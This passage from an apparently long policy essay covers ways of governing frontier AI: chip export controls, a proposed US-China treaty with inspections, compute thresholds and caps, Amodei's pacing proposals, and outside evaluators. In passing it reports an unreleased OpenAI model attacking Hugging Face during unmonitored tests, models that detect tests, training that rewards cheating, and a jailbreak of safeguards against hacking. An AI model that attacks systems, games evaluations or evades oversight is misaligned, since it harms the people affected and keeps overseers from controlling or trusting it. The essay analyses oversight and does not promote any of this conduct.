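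Chip controls can do damage by giving rivals an incentive to build a second supply chain. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own innovation, while very loose ones encourage evasion. The assessments he cites disagree about how far China has got. Some put its chipmaking generations behind, while others describe its newest chips as close to recent Western designs.

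A pause would still be possible if China had its own chip supply chain. If China joined a treaty, inspectors could count chips at its factories as well as at TSMC's. They would have more plants to watch, but these are huge and well known. If China refused to join, however, threatening to cut off its chips would no longer put much pressure on it. The bargaining power that export controls provide therefore shrinks as Chinese production improves. If the US wants to use that power to secure inspections, it will probably get a better deal sooner than later.

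Distrust may be harder to overcome than any gap in the technology. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan partly because it seemed to make American dominance permanent, and China could see a freeze on AI the same way. The United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China, and under the MIRI treaty American companies could keep using it to run their existing models. Yet Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. Both countries would have grounds to object, since the United States could no longer extend its lead through new models and China could no longer close the gap. Unlike export controls, however, the treaty would give China an equal vote on the governing council.

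Scher and Thiergart also mention that if export controls and very strong security preserved the American lead, the US government could regulate frontier AI at home, at least in the short term, without an international agreement. That would avoid the problem of mutual inspection, but only while the lead lasted.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

So far the two governments have agreed to little more than talks. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The next exchange in the dialogue is due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the Chinese one says "AI". President Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general,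 so the title doesn't mean the talks are about systems far beyond human ability. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording and called for more exchanges and a search for consensus. The ministry had been less friendly that month to calls for a slower pace, which it dismissed as fearmongering.

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail about the aims. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, he said the two countries were setting up a direct channel for prompt warnings about serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology subject to human judgement. He did not mention limits on training, chip counts or inspections.

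Even the incident channel will take work to set up. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first need rules requiring its companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on what is serious enough to pass on. He suggests a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might have led to a warning under Triolo's standard but perhaps not under Chan's.

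Chris McGuire, a former official on the National Security Council, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He argues that China is near enough to the frontier to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He still thinks talks could help each side understand the risks and build some confidence.

That would fit the MIRI plan. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist, so they propose to build up to it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building. Barnett suggests that the two countries tell each other where their large data centres are and how capable their unpublished models have become. An incident channel is a smaller step in the same direction. Barnett also points to the START treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive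 monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of START I. But the two countries had negotiated over nuclear arms for decades before they signed it, and both already accepted that the weapons were dangerous.

Some of the pressure for better tools comes from inside the industry, where almost 1,400 employees signed the statement on pacing. Any pace would be hard to agree on if nobody could check it. The signatures show that many people close to the technology want the option, but not that either government is willing to open its data centres.

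### Who would control the controllers

A regime strong enough to stop OpenAI and its Chinese competitors would have powers that could be abused. It would keep track of nearly every large cluster and thousands of researchers, and it would approve or refuse training runs. According to Ansari, established AI companies might use the rules to shut out newcomers, authoritarian governments might use them against their opponents, and countries that import all their chips might become dependent on the few that make them.

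Scher and colleagues accept that parts of their plan could serve authoritarian ends, but argue that the present course is worse. They say that if a company built an aligned superintelligence, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world, with little to stop them from keeping that power permanently. A treaty would at least give societies time to set up better institutions first. They propose to limit abuse by defining the inspectors' powers narrowly, sharing control among countries and making the process transparent. They note that the American government already inspects nuclear facilities, controls exports and restricts some nuclear research.

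This reply is most persuasive to people who expect superintelligence soon and think its makers could control it. MIRI considers controllable superintelligence very unlikely with present methods, so its main reason for the treaty is to prevent extinction. It offers the argument about concentrated power to people who are more optimistic about control. Someone who expects AI to improve slowly and spread widely has less to fear from a handful of people at one company. For that person, the treaty would bring certain and immediate surveillance in exchange for protection against an unlikely danger.

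The treaty's design also affects how much power it concentrates. An off-switch in every chip would let whoever held the codes remotely disable another country's computers, and Ansari doubts that many countries would accept one. Some engineers have proposed requiring several governments to approve each use of the switch, but nobody has worked out a detailed design. Inspectors in data centres are slower and more expensive, but a government that thinks they are abusing their position can send them home. The MIRI draft gives the United States and China a veto over the technical body's decisions, which protects them from each other. Other countries would have much less protection because those two decide who else joins the council.

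A shorter pause would need fewer of these measures. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would keep GPT-5-level models out of reach until 2029 without any restrictions on research. That might be enough for governments that wanted two years of safety work rather than decades. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the limit would work only until the end of 2027. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some research restrictions for any pause longer than a few months.

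## Limiting the leading developers through domestic rules on compute

The United States doesn't need China's consent to limit American companies. Congress could cap the compute that the leading developers use, and each would know that its American rivals faced the same cap. Congress has not done so. The rules in force in Europe and California require developers to test, plan and report once a model is large enough, but don't limit how large a model they can train. Several proposals from 2026 go further, though the most prominent, by Dario Amodei, would limit capability instead of compute.

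### Thresholds that trigger duties

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, protect it against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The EU can enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026).

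California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations to report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. This requirement addresses misalignment more directly than anything in the export rules. But thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with SB 53 that is separate from its own safety policy, so the plan a company publishes need not be the one that guides its work.

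The thresholds also measure danger poorly. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which puts it above the European threshold and below the Californian one. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* reports that a small amount of extra training in reasoning let OpenAI's o1 far outscore GPT-4o on hard science and mathematics questions. It adds that the same compute would have barely changed the scores if OpenAI had spent it on more pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. A rule based on total operations counts both uses equally. According to the *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report*, thresholds also become less useful as more of a model's performance comes from the compute it uses to answer questions after training.

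*Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, June 2026) proposes a federal law that would make better use of a compute threshold. Any model trained with more than a set amount of compute would go to a qualified outside tester, who would assess it for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the model's deployment if the risk was unacceptable. Amodei compares this to how aviation regulators certify aircraft. The threshold only determines which models are tested, and the tests examine what each model does. But if the government can block only deployment, the rule comes too late for a model that does damage while it is still inside the company. OpenAI, for example, never planned to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

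Governments could also learn about training runs from the companies that rent out chips. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers report foreign customers who train large models. The proposal didn't cover American customers, but President Biden's 2023 executive order required domestic developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The government would need to know that a large run was under way before it could stop it, and it could learn this from either kind of report.

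### Caps on what the chips do

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest limiting the share of a company's compute used to make models more capable. In their example, a company that uses 66 percent of its compute for this work cuts the share to 20 percent and uses 51 percent to serve customers. The company would keep all its chips and could earn more from them in the short run.

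To make this checkable, the company would log every job on its chips, recording the person responsible, the type of chip, the time, and the code and data used. It would convert its use of different chips into a common unit and sort the jobs using AI and human reviewers. Any job that improved capabilities at all would count towards the cap, even if it also improved safety. About every two weeks, the company would publish the totals, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 projects chosen at random from those not classed as capabilities work, and an outside auditor would verify them.

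Dean and Larsen admit that a company determined to cheat could get around this basic version by doing research on chips it rented elsewhere or by labeling capabilities work as something else. They think extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company that reported 20 percent might be using 26.

On the Institute for Progress' figures, doubling compute moves a developer ahead by about 3.25 months. Cutting the share from 66 to 20 percent reduces it by a factor of 3.3, or about 1.7 doublings, so the company would reach each level of capability about 5.6 months later. Hidden research using 6 percent of its compute would shorten that delay by a little over a month. The delay would happen only once, because 20 percent of a growing stock of chips grows at the same rate as 66 percent. A regulator that wanted a lasting slowdown would have to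 keep lowering the share or freeze the absolute amount of compute, and better methods would gradually weaken even a freeze.

A simpler proposal is the first option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. A government could enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their compute on running models. That would be easier to audit than a 20 percent limit, because any large training run would be a violation. IFP would instead wait until automated AI research passed a threshold of severe risk, and then give companies incentives to move compute from that research into applications or other uses. This would restrict companies less if the danger never arrived, but somebody would have to recognise the threshold in time.

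A government could also attach conditions to domestic chip sales, for example by letting Nvidia sell large orders only to companies that accept audits. This would need a new law and wouldn't cover chips that developers already own. Limits on data centres act even earlier. New York's legislature passed the first statewide moratorium on them in June 2026. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who wrote before the governor had decided whether to sign it, list it with rules on energy use and electricity bills, alongside pauses in tax incentives in Illinois and Ohio, rather than in their separate category for the safety of frontier models. Companies could build in other states instead, so such laws would slow the leading developers only if many states passed them.

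| Instrument | Who holds it | What it measures | When it acts | Effect on a model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds in the EU and California | The European Commission, the state of California | Operations used in training | Once a model crosses the threshold | Indirect, through required tests, plans and reports |
| Mandatory testing above a threshold (proposed) | A federal agency or licensed testers | Compute first, then the model's abilities and conduct | After training, before release | Direct, if a failed test leads to changes |
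| Cloud reporting (proposed for foreign customers) | The Commerce Department, through cloud companies | Who is training and on what scale | Before or during training | None |
| Cap on capabilities research (proposed) | A regulator with outside auditors | Share of chip-hours | Before and during training | None, though auditors see what the work is |
| Conditions on domestic chip sales (hypothetical) | The federal government, through chip sellers | Chips bought | Before training | Only if the conditions require safety work |
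| Limits on data centres | States, localities and utilities | Power or new construction | Often years before training | None |

### Amodei's second essay

Amodei published the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. It outlines a law built on five principles. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describe them in detail:

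1. Developers assess the risks of a frontier model before they train it or use it internally, as well as before they sell it.
2. Government agencies or licensed private testers examine models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government can block a release or an internal training run.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each company, much as bank examiners do.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a significantly more powerful model to help build later ones.
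5. An agency stops companies from training or deploying models that pass certain levels of capability without matching safeguards.

The second principle goes well beyond his June proposal, which would have let the government block only deployment. Parekh thinks the second and fifth principles together come close to requiring a licence to train.

Under the fifth, Amodei considered capping the compute that companies spend on capabilities research, as Dean and Larsen suggest, but he now prefers capability thresholds. Parekh explains that these reward a company for making its models safer, whereas a cap only slows it down. Capability thresholds, however, require somebody to measure capability and judge the safeguards, and the testing failures of 2026 show how easily that can go wrong. Chip-hours are a crude measure, but a model that detects a test can't change how many it used.

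The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei compares to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, according to UA.News. The limit would impose a wait that the responsible agency could extend considerably, with narrow exemptions for safety work. Anthropic says it already applies a shorter wait to itself. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the 14 days could grow over time.

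How much either wait would matter depends on how often new models arrive. METR identified three unreleased Anthropic models, which The Indian Express reports finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. That is about one every six weeks. If the wait applied to each model, a 14-day wait would keep the newest one out of capabilities research for a third of the time before its successor was ready. A wait of 60 to 90 days would be longer than the gap between models, so researchers would always be working with a model one to three generations old. Because the wait recurs with each model, it would slow the pace of progress, which a single cut in compute would not. But a company could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps and arguing that none was significantly more powerful than the last.

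Nobody outside Anthropic seems to be checking the 14-day wait. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that the essay lets an evaluator judge which work counts as safety work but doesn't say that anyone verifies the wait or logs which jobs used the new model. Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Outside checks would be easy to add, since Anthropic already has outside evaluators in its offices, and Dean and Larsen suggest that their system of logs could also verify such waits.

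Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect its weights better and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Smaller experiments continued during the delay. Outsiders never saw the original schedule, but Tech Trenches still believes there was a delay, because Anthropic had mentioned one of more than a month in its stock market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

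The essay is also much tougher than the draft bill Anthropic had been showing Congress, which leaked in October. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would have let only the Commerce Department go to court to stop a model, and only if the model posed an imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. The Hugging Face attack, which did minimal economic damage, fell far below that threshold. The draft would also have overridden some state rules, while the essay says states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. Anthropic said after the leak that it would revise the language on state law. Until it publishes a new bill, it is hard to know which version it would push for.

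Others object that even Amodei's essay proposes too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay the same day as Amodei's, calling for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, but Parekh observes that they give the government no role and propose no enforcement.

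### Export controls on an American model

The US government has already used export controls to force a leading developer to restrict access to its models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser say this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of to chips.

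Graylin and Rosenwasser don't identify the legal provision behind the order. The bureau's main powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the bureau's regulations treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. That would explain why the order concerned nationality as well as location. The department had reversed its decision on Fable 5 by 1 July, when Graylin and Rosenwasser published their article, so the ban on that model lasted less than three weeks.

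The stated concern was a possible jailbreak, a way for users to trick the models into ignoring their safeguards against hacking. That is a concern about misuse, and the order addressed only misuse by foreigners, though an American could have used the same trick. As Graylin and Rosenwasser describe it, the order neither required Anthropic to change the models nor prevented its American staff from running them as agents inside the company, so a misaligned model would have been as dangerous there as before.

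The order did cause trouble inside American labs. Graylin and Rosenwasser say it locked most of the labs' engineers out of their own flagship models, because up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading labs are foreign-born. This overstates the effect, since many people born abroad are now American citizens. Graylin and Rosenwasser also connect the order to the Chinese company Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 one day later. Z.ai did advertise a model that American officials couldn't take away, but it can't have trained that model in a day.

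Graylin and Rosenwasser think the administration used exactly the power that Amodei asked for in June. The result was similar, but he had asked for an outside assessment first and for protection against arbitrary decisions. In November he asked again for a defined administrative process. The episode shows that the government can act against a favoured developer within hours, but not that it would do so over a model's own behaviour when no foreigner was involved.

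### Evaluators, audits and the White House Accord

Some measures don't depend on chips. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish their findings without prior approval, although Anthropic may redact information such as customer data and certain details of model architecture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. It argues that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, and need deep access because Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety.

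Evaluators with this access can check things that chip counts don't show, such as whether training rewards cheating or whether anyone monitors a risky test. OpenAI ran no automated monitors on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, and an outside evaluator might well have asked why. But evaluators can only report problems. Bank examiners are backed by a regulator that can order a bank to stop, and METR has no similar backing unless Congress passes a law like the one Amodei proposes.

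Evaluators also can't publish everything they see. In METR's separate study of how fast AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR could tell readers that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether the missing evidence mattered to the conclusions. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR takes no payment for its work but accepts access and free use of models from the companies. This is a much weaker tie than a fee, but METR couldn't do this work if the companies stopped giving it access.

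The White House Accord on Super Intelligence extends a weaker version of the same idea to more companies. President Trump signed it on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

Compute limits broadly govern scale and speed, while audits cover training and use, but the division isn't exact. An auditor enforcing Dean and Larsen's cap would have to read code and ask what each project was for, and would learn a good deal about how the company trains its models. The fourth of Amodei's principles restricts how a company uses a finished model without limiting its chips. A limit on training compute alone might miss the fastest-growing source of speed, since METR is confident that Anthropic's acceleration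 did not come from training compute growing faster.

### Speed as a safety measure

Even a rule that only slows a developer down can reduce the danger from misalignment because, as Amodei argued in September, safety work needs time to keep up. In Joe Carlsmith's model, a developer is safe while its capability frontier stays inside its safety range. Suppose the frontier is six months of progress short of the edge of that range, and safety research extends the range by one month of progress every month. If capabilities grow 1.9 times as fast as the range, they reach its edge in less than seven months, and if they grow 1.25 times as fast, they take two years. If a cap on compute holds them to the same speed as the range, they never reach the edge, and the developer stays safe even though the cap does not directly change any model's behaviour.

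The numbers are invented, apart from the 1.9, which is METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up. They also depend on the assumption that safety research continues at its old speed under the cap. It could instead speed up if staff who can no longer work on capabilities move to safety, as some of Anthropic's did during its delay. It could also slow down if safety researchers need the newest models to learn anything useful. And if the safety range isn't growing at all, a slower developer will still leave it, only later.

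### A government that wants its companies to lead

The leading developers' closest competitors are other American companies, so a domestic limit that binds them all would remove much of the pressure on each to hurry, which export controls can't do. The limit would also give up some of the lead over China. Amodei wants to protect that lead while American companies slow down, and according to thezvi, he supports three bills on chips for this purpose: the MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security Acts. A government could then both deny chips to China and limit their use at home.

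The Trump administration has been eager to use the first lever but reluctant to use the second. Its executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary 30-day cyber review before release and, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser, disclaimed any licensing. Scripps News says the administration has encouraged companies to police themselves on safety. Officials who regard the race with China as decisive will see a compute cap as harmful to the country, even if they accept that it makes the companies safer. The chip industry also has reason to object because, as Parekh points out, a cap would directly reduce demand for chips.

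Graylin and Rosenwasser reply that caution would not be unilateral. China has required security assessments of public AI services for years, and companies had registered more than 700 models by the end of 2025. This shows that China regulates AI, but the reviews take place before a service reaches the public, and they don't limit how much compute a Chinese developer may use or what it does with a model internally. A Chinese rival could comply with all of them and still catch up with an American company that had slowed down.

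The politics may shift in 2027, since Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive legislation. Any bill would need the president's signature, or enough votes to override his veto. States can act without the president, and California already has jurisdiction over several leading developers. It could tighten SB 53 to require outside tests before internal use, but it would have more trouble capping compute, because a company can train its models in a data centre in another state.
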